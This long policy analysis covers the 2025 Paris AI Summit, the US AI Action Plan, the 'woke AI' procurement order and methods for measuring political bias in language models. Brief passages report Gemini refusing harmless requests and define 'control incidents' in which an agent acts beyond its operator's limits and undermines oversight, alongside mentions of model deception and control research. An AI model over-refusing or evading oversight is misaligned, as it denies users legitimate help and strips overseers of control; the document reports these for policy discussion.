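Vance worded this carefully, saying that leaders "ought to ask" whether a safety rule benefits the people or the incumbent. That is a sensible question, and it applies equally to companies that lobby against rules. But answering it requires examining specific rules, and Vance went straight on to social agendas without examining any.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, an analysis from Oxford's AI ethics institute, Vance's critics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green agree with him that safety rules can entrench dominant companies. But they argue that anyone serious about this problem should also enforce antitrust law. They note that Vance once called for breaking up Google, but they doubt that the Trump administration will follow through.

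### The declaration that the US and UK refused to sign

The summit ended with a short declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China, India and France, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. They affirmed that AI should be, among other things, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but made no new safety commitments. The declaration mentions gender equality, linguistic diversity and the danger of market concentration, but not catastrophic risk.

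The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the declaration, the first time either country had done so in the summit series. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the "harder questions around national security". It denied following Washington. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and his coauthors suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States.

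The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign. CSIS reports that it disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, the two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons, since the British wanted more on security and the Americans wanted less on several subjects that matter to the ethics side. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher's claim that the United States had forbidden any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text names the United Nations more than once and discusses AI's energy use, so either the claim is wrong or the Americans failed to get most of what they demanded.

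*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both countries also declined to sign two other statements. One, on labor, addressed bias more directly by encouraging safeguards against it in hiring and management systems. The other concerned military AI.

### Supporters and critics

Vance's supporters welcomed the change of subject. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises his "full-throated rejection" of precautionary European regulation and calls Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". As examples, it quotes phrases such as "unsafe, ineffective, or biased" from Biden-era documents and names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a civil rights document, and Executive Order 14110, which included rules for frontier models. It treats both as products of one pessimistic outlook,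 much as Vance did. Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" and made the same argument against proposed laws in American states such as Colorado and California, which he compared to Europe's.

Safety advocates were angry with the French hosts as well as with Vance. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that, days before Vance spoke, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called the silence on catastrophic risk in a leaked draft of the declaration "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, blamed the text's weakness for the two refusals. In a statement to Euronews, he called it "appeasing words that lack substance" (Davies 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). A few safety advocates applauded the American refusal,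 although the administration's reported reasons had little to do with theirs.

The ethics side also had complaints. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the declaration didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Kak and her codirector Sarah Myers West objected to the idea of an AI race, which Vance had relied on heavily. They said the race narrows people's choices in ways that "only concentrate power in a handful of tech firms". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of the few critics to combine the two agendas. His *Everything I warned about in Taming Silicon Valley* listed bias alongside cybercrime and misinformation as risks that would now go unregulated.

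Others on the ethics side were glad that safety had become less prominent. Tasioulas and his coauthors welcomed the declaration's shift from existential threats to human rights and the future of work. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, repeats the argument that fears of extinction distract from "real and urgent risks". He counts biological weapons and cyberattacks among the real risks, so he mainly objects to the fear of losing control of AI. He wished the United States and Britain had signed the declaration, because their signatures would have helped to marginalize that fear.

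Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. MacCarthy approved of the name but worried about reports that the institute would pay less attention to algorithmic bias, which he thought every AI testing body should assess. He had hoped that governments would drop the speculative part of AI safety and keep the work on bias, but nothing in Vance's speech suggested that the United States would do so.

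## The AI Action Plan: what it cut and what it kept

On July 23, 2025, five months after Vance's speech, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and quotes Vance's warning against onerous regulation. Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and crypto) and Marco Rubio (national security). Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

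The plan drops nearly everything on discrimination but keeps a good deal of what safety researchers had asked for, even though the speech might have led listeners to expect it to drop both agendas. The safety measures it keeps are mostly justified on national security grounds and voluntary for AI developers.

### Recommendations without legal force

The plan creates no law. The White House called its contents "policy recommendations", and *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, calls them "nonbinding policy goals". An agency can act on a recommendation only under powers it already has.

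GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 recommendations in the plan, while Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. One recommendation, on national security evaluations, appears twice in identical words. Most name a lead agency, but hardly any have a deadline. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. Trump gave parts of the plan legal force on the day it came out by signing executive orders on data center construction, exports of American AI, and which language models agencies may buy.

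### Bias and misinformation

The plan's recommendations on bias appear under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". There are three:

- NIST should strip its AI Risk Management Framework of anything about misinformation, climate change, or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).
- The government should contract only with frontier developers who ensure that their language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", a condition that Trump took up in that day's purchasing order.
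- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June, should study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers.

The recommendations on purchasing and on Chinese models treat bias as a matter of what a model tells its users. Studying Chinese models for party propaganda is a kind of bias testing, so the White House evidently believed that measuring political bias in a model is possible for the government and worthwhile. It recommended nothing similar for discrimination. Neither "discrimination" nor "civil rights" appears in the plan's three pillars, which are reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

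The plan comes closest to addressing discrimination when it recommends that NIST help agencies evaluate their AI systems for "compliance with existing law". Existing law forbids many kinds of discrimination, so NIST could include tests for it, but NIST could also follow the recommendation without mentioning discrimination.

### The unfinished revision of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, so deleting words from it changes nobody's legal duties. But organizations use it to decide what to check for, and it covers both danger and discrimination, listing "safe" and "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

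How much NIST has to remove depends on how it reads the instruction. On a narrow reading, it would delete Govern 3, in which it tells organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. That provision is mainly about who manages the risks, so deleting it would have little direct effect on how anyone tests a model. On a broad reading, NIST would also remove the fairness characteristic and the executive summary's warning that uncontrolled AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". Companies that rely on the framework would then have no federal prompt to look for biased results.

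The White House's wording fits the narrow reading better, since it mentions DEI but not fairness or harmful bias. But agencies sometimes cut more than a president asks, as OMB did when it dropped the words "equity" and "bias" from its main AI memo.

NIST hasn't shown which reading it prefers. In the summer of 2026 its website still carried the 2023 text, including Govern 3, with a notice that a revision was "in progress". No revision appears to have come out by early December. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, still listed the framework under its original name. It also listed a concept note for a companion guide on critical infrastructure, so the agency was extending the old framework while rewriting it.

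Deleting a few phrases would take little time, so NIST is probably either rewriting much more than the plan asked for or in no hurry. The original framework was slow too, taking 18 months and involving more than 240 organizations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST describes the result as a "consensus resource". A version revised on White House instructions would have a weaker claim to that description.

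### Deregulation and the Federal Trade Commission

Other recommendations target regulation in general. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal those rules. Agencies that award AI-related funding would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective. The White House said the federal government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it didn't explain which laws qualify. A state could lose funding over a law against biased hiring software or one on safety plans for frontier models. The funding threat later became part of a larger campaign against state AI laws.

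The plan also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The review would check that no investigation begun under Biden relied on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It would also cover all the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and the FTC would try to change or cancel any that were too burdensome.

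The review has led the FTC to cancel at least one settlement. On December 22, 2025, it set aside its agreement with Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews, among other things. The FTC had accused Rytr in September 2024 of giving people the means to deceive consumers, and Rytr had settled by agreeing to stop offering any service that generates reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the cancellation the agency's first action to implement the plan.

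In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners write that the plan "requires" them to conduct the review, a strong word for a recommendation. Their legal argument has three steps:

1. A company can be liable for putting a tool in other people's hands if it supplies deceptive material itself, if the product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that customers will use the product to break the law.
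2. The complaint against Rytr established none of these. It conceded that people could use the service to draft honest reviews. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them. It also failed to show that the service was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, which a separate charge of unfairness required.
3. Without a violation, the settlement protected nobody, so any burden it placed on AI innovation was undue.

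This reasoning makes the Rytr case a poor test of what the plan changed. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made much the same argument in a dissent ten months before the plan existed, and the FTC should probably set aside a settlement with no legal basis whatever its effect on innovation. A better test would be a case in which punishing a company that clearly broke the law slows its AI work. The commissioners promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead customers about what their AI can do.

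The principle in the Rytr case could affect safety policy, although the case involved neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk. In an FTC press release, consumer protection director Christopher Mufarrige objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Many safety proposals call for developers to prevent customers from misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon. However, the legal test for unfairness weighs likely injury against benefits, and an engineered virus would count as a far greater injury than a fake review.

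### The safety work that survived

One section of the plan, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", calls for work that AI safety researchers could have requested themselves. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness research tries to make systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood. It recommended a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and a hackathon for academics to look for flaws in AI systems. Its reason was largely military, since commanders can't easily rely on systems whose behavior they can't predict.

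The plan also calls for an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST would publish guidance on evaluating AI, federal science agencies would develop better ways to measure what models do, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. Regulators would explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. The plan attributes slow AI adoption in sectors such as health care to complex regulation, but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". This is close to Alondra Nelson's argument in Paris that safety and progress can support each other.

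The AI Action Plan warned that frontier models could create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It called for CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with developers. It also argued that because American models are ahead, their dangers are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, a reason that Biden's order had not given.

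| Concern | Biden's order (2023) | Action plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of frontier models | Developers had to report test results | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers |
| Large training runs | Developers had to report current and planned runs | No reporting by American developers; agencies gather intelligence on foreign projects |
| Theft of models | Developers had to report how they guarded model weights | Agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders |
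| Synthetic DNA | Agencies funding life-science research had to make grantees use suppliers that screen orders | Institutions with federal research funding must use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers |
| Evasion of human control | One of three examples of a dangerous ability | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | Assignments to agencies in several fields | Not mentioned |

On synthetic DNA, the plan is arguably stricter than Biden's order. The White House asked for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for someone turned away by one company to order from another.

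The recommendations on incident response cover what happens when AI systems fail or come under attack. Agencies would add AI to the playbooks they use for cyber incidents, and Homeland Security would set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats.

### What the plan leaves out

None of these measures requires frontier developers to do anything. The plan sets no penalty for a company that refuses to let CAISI test its model. Its only condition on how developers build their models is that those seeking federal contracts keep their language models free of "top-down" ideological bias. A company could still sell the government a model that nobody outside the company had tested for whether it could help with biological weapons.

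The three pillars also never mention loss of human control, catastrophe or extinction. In the introduction, the White House promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but this is broad enough to cover almost anything and doesn't commit anyone to looking for these dangers in particular. The research on control is more relevant, because methods that keep a military system within its limits could also help if a model tried to escape them. But the White House treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI. It recommended looking for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, and never raised the possibility that an American model might deceive its developers.

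The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, has a similar gap. The White House lists their benefits for startups, academics and organizations with sensitive data, and leaves the decision to release them to developers. Many safety researchers worry that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that the developer can't take it back. The plan warns elsewhere that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, but it doesn't connect that risk to open-weight models.

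### Supporters, critics and a rival plan

The plan pleased some of the companies it was meant to help. Meta welcomed changes that support investment, and IBM's chief executive praised the plan for prioritizing open innovation, according to *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, an assessment by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

The plan also pleased some advocates of more oversight, to whom Vance's speech had offered little. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises "forward-thinking policies that increase oversight" in six areas. It describes the research on interpretability, control and robustness as the heart of the plan, and many of the provisions as part of a growing bipartisan consensus. The group objected to the funding limits and the purchasing condition,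 which it thought might alienate Republicans who value state autonomy and Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias. That objection is mostly about keeping a political coalition together, rather than the more direct harm to people who lose jobs to biased screening programs.

More than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Partnership on AI quotes its aims as "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". Safety and civil rights advocates received the White House plan differently, which makes sense given what each found in it. Safety advocates found research programs and tests they could defend, even if they wanted them to be compulsory. Civil rights advocates found no program on discrimination, only an instruction to delete words from the NIST framework.

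### What agencies had done by late 2026

Partnership on AI warned that it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. A year later, the Wilson Center listed requests for information, model evaluations, new standards, grants and purchasing arrangements, and GovCIO Media reported that several recommendations had become working programs. Both accounts describe activity, and because an agency can respond to a recommendation by asking the public for comments, a long list of responses is weak evidence that anything has become safer.

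Evaluation is one area with visible progress. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data presumably helps because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. CAISI also expanded its voluntary testing of frontier models during the year. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, which safety researchers often measure for dangerous tasks such as making a weapon.

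The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, thought that rapid gains in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient. But they found that the White House had departed from the plan in its handling of security vulnerabilities, and that this left markets uncertain.

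Work on AI incidents has also gone beyond the plan. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing them, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the resulting report, cites the action plan as its motivation. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions".

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the limits its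 operator has set or the measures that ensure human oversight. The definition therefore excludes ordinary misuse and describes the risk that Vance left out when he compared AI to a sword.

The AI Action Plan never mentioned loss of control. Fifteen months later, federal agencies were advising developers on how to watch for it, shut down the agent, and check that their containment works before restarting. All ten recommended practices are voluntary, including notifying the government.

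## The order against "woke AI" and whether neutrality can be measured

On July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which turned the plan's advice on buying language models into an instruction to agencies. They must buy only large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order places no duties on companies that don't sell to the government. Agencies now have to judge whether a model is neutral, and researchers don't agree on how to do that.

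### How the order defines DEI

The word "woke" appears only in the order's title. In the body of the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump wrote that DEI includes four things "in the AI context":

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes
- incorporating concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
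- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

This list mixes errors, ideas and illegal acts. Few people would defend a model that distorts facts, and civil rights groups have campaigned against race and sex discrimination for decades. The ideas are harder to exclude, because a model can hardly explain American debates about policing or housing without mentioning systemic racism. Trump didn't say whether a model may describe such an idea without endorsing it.

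Trump also wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". AI safety researchers use "existential" for risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Trump used it for a threat to product quality, in an order that doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The word choice may be ordinary political emphasis.

### The Gemini images

Trump's order gave three examples of the problem. In one, a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. In the third, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump named no company, but all three examples closely match complaints about Google's Gemini in February 2024, so they may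 all come from one product in one month, almost a year and a half before the order.

Google had recently let Gemini users generate images of people, and users soon posted pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and people of color in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google paused the feature on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told employees that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable". Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

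The tuning had a reasonable purpose. Image generators learn from existing pictures, and early ones tended to draw doctors and executives as white men. Google also has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may not want the same kind of person every time. The tuning addressed a real bias, but Google also applied it where it made no sense.

The case supports Trump's complaint that developers can sacrifice accuracy to social goals. It supports a federal rule less strongly, because public embarrassment made Google stop within weeks. But a government buyer can't rely on public scrutiny to expose subtler errors, such as a slanted summary of a policy debate that few people outside the agency will read. The apocalypse example differs because the model made a bad moral judgment about an absurd question, which no historical record could show to be wrong.

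### Truth-seeking, neutrality and disclosure

The order has two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. No LLM fully complies with a literal reading of this principle, since all of them sometimes make things up. Trump allowed for this by telling OMB to account for technical limitations in its guidance.

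"Ideological neutrality" requires LLMs to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Under that exception, vendors can comply through disclosure. Trump told OMB to let them be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Read generously, the exception would let a company sell the government a model with an openly declared slant. A strict reading would rule this out because the exception covers encoding judgments, not manipulating answers in favor of a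 dogma.

The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule on encoding judgments. A model can pick up a slant from its training text, or from the people who rate its answers, without anyone choosing it. The ban on manipulating answers might still cover such a slant, but "manipulate" suggests a deliberate act too.

Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor must pay to decommission the model. Trump set no cap on that payment. He also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

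### From the order to contracts

OMB's guidance was due on November 20, 2025, but came three weeks late, on December 11. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued as memo M-26-04, tells agencies how to apply the order. It reproduces both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It sets no test of neutrality and no passing score, and relies on paperwork instead.

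Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a "model card"), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

- system prompts, especially on how the model should respond when information is contradictory or open to interpretation
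- the kinds of output that content moderation and safety filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- changes the vendor made to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government

The last item covers American states as well as foreign countries, so a vendor that changed its model to comply with a state law against biased hiring tools might have to tell a federal buyer about the change.

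The requirements applied to new contracts immediately, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Under the memo, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism about vendors is fair, but an outside evaluator would also have to decide what "neutral" means.

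Agencies then had to turn the memo into contract language. The Department of Energy published its version on May 8, about two months after the deadline. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, published one draft in March and another in June. The wording changed a good deal across these versions.

| Document | Names DEI as a dogma? | What it asks of the vendor | If the vendor fails |
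|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) | Yes | A model developed in accordance with both principles | Time to fix the problem; vendor pays decommissioning costs on termination |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | No | Documents showing compliance | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
| GSA's first draft (March 2026) | Yes | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Suspension; vendor pays decommissioning costs on termination |
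| Energy's clause (May 2026) | No | Default answers that favor no party, ideology or viewpoint | Time to fix the problem, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| GSA's second draft (June 2026) | No | Must ensure compliance | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem; decommissioning costs have a cap |

The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is the most even-handed of these because it treats every party and viewpoint alike. It doesn't yet cover the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

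GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, forbade contractors to intentionally encode ideological judgments and was stricter than the order in making no exception for judgments that users can see. It also let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, which it didn't have to disclose. Keeping benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also meant a vendor could fail a test it had never seen, under a definition of bias that nobody had explained to it.

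Another provision in GSA's March draft said that the AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Such policies can lead a system to refuse to help with a dangerous pathogen as well as to discuss a political topic, so GSA risked overriding a company's safeguards against misuse while trying to remove its political preferences. GSA said, however, that vendors would not have to retrain their models, and it dropped the provision in June.

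*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identifies the neutrality rules as the one area where the June draft was stricter. A contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by citing reasonable efforts. GSA also listed ways bias might enter, including fine-tuning, training data selection and system prompts. But vendors gained some protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have to give a vendor enough information to understand why it had failed, and the vendor wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets or model weights.

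The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil society organizations asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles from the redraft altogether. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies also objected to parts of the redraft, and the principles were one of the industry's main complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued a clause around October 1 as a "deviation", which let it change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 and included some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

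The Pentagon issued its own guidance a day later. National security systems are exempt, but the military also buys AI for ordinary office work. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, a senior purchasing official, told the armed services that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. He gave them templates for choosing which documents to request, soliciting bids and writing contracts, and let them adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

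The best-known case of the government dropping an AI vendor in this period had a different cause. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its model.

### An example: pictures for a park leaflet

Suppose a company sells the National Park Service a chatbot that can also draw pictures for leaflets. The chatbot's system prompt requires it to show people of varied races and both sexes in every image.

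The chatbot is an LLM, so M-26-04 covers it. If the company sold only an image generator, the Park Service would have to apply the memo's documentation rules "where practicable". Either way, the system prompt isn't on the basic list of documents, so the company has to hand it over only if the Park Service asks for the additional information.

If an employee asks for a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence and the model draws several Black women among the signers, the picture violates the truth-seeking principle. The company can't fix this just by disclosing its system prompt, because the exception for judgments that users can see applies only to the neutrality principle.

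Next, the employee asks for a family hiking in Yosemite. The family is imaginary, so the model can't get its race wrong. However, the instruction to vary race looks like the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" in Trump's definition of DEI. The company's best defense is to show the instruction to the tool's users, for example on its help page. Filing a copy with the contracting officer would be a weaker defense, because the exception depends on what the "end user" can readily see. On a strict reading of the order, even the help page might not be enough.

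The company could rewrite the instruction so that the model follows the historical record and the user's description, and varies people's appearance only when neither specifies it. That would fix the picture of the signers and would probably have prevented Gemini's most embarrassing images, but it wouldn't settle whether the hikers are a problem.

Or the company could delete the instruction. The model might then draw nearly every hiker as white, if most hikers in its training pictures are white. Nobody intended this result, so the order gives the Park Service little reason to object. The Energy Department's clause would make deletion riskier, because it requires vendors to test for "demographic" bias as well as ideological bias. In agencies without such a clause, deletion is the safest choice for a company worried about its contract, whether or not it makes the pictures more representative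 of the park's visitors.

### How researchers measure political slant

Vought named one method, testing "prompt pairs", but left the details to vendors. Two of the largest developers had published their own tests shortly before his memo.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, five on each topic. One of the five is neutral, one is mildly liberal, one is mildly conservative, and two are emotionally charged, one in each direction. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country "is being invaded".

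One of OpenAI's models then graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

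OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This figure understates how often political answers are biased, because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, homework and code. If one answer in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political answers were biased, which is still low but a hundred times the overall rate.

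Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposite requests, such as essays for and against the same policy. A model does well if it gives both sides equally thorough and helpful answers. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and graded the answers with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
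| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic regards the differences among the top four as too small to matter. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini came first under the same conditions.

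Anthropic had used its own model to grade its rivals, which could raise suspicion, so it repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models could still share the same errors. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

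Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's test as a response to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The test's timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic had been training its models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and reporting on political bias since February 2025, before Trump signed the order.

Both companies wrote the rules for judging their own products. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions in a 2025 study. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral position, which more users trusted. This is good evidence that Trump's complaint went beyond a few embarrassing images, and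 that at least some of the slant is easy to reduce.

### Why a neutral score depends on the test

These results don't contradict each other, because each test uses a different definition of neutral. OpenAI compares answers with its own standard of objectivity, and Anthropic compares a model's treatment of one side with its treatment of the other. Hall and his coauthors measure how readers perceive the answer. An earlier test, OpinionQA, compares a model's views with opinion polls, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* explains.

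A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anthropic's main score measures whether a model responds equally well to requests from opposing sides. A model could write excellent essays for and against a wealth tax, score close to 100%, and still favor the tax whenever a user makes it choose.

Polls have a different weakness as a baseline. If 60% of Americans support a policy, it is unclear whether a neutral model should support it, support it 60% of the time, or decline to take a position. A model that matched American opinion would also look slanted in most other countries and would have to change its answers as opinion changed. Readers' perceptions of bias also depend on who is asked, since a fair answer can look biased to people used to hearing one side.

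The choice of questions matters just as much. A model that takes the liberal side on immigration and the conservative side on nuclear power would give liberal answers 80% of the time on a test with eight questions about immigration and two about nuclear power. If the numbers were reversed, it would give liberal answers 20% of the time. Anthropic weighted all its pairs equally and acknowledged that an ideal test might give more weight to the subjects people care about most. But then the result would depend on which party had been more successful at setting the agenda.

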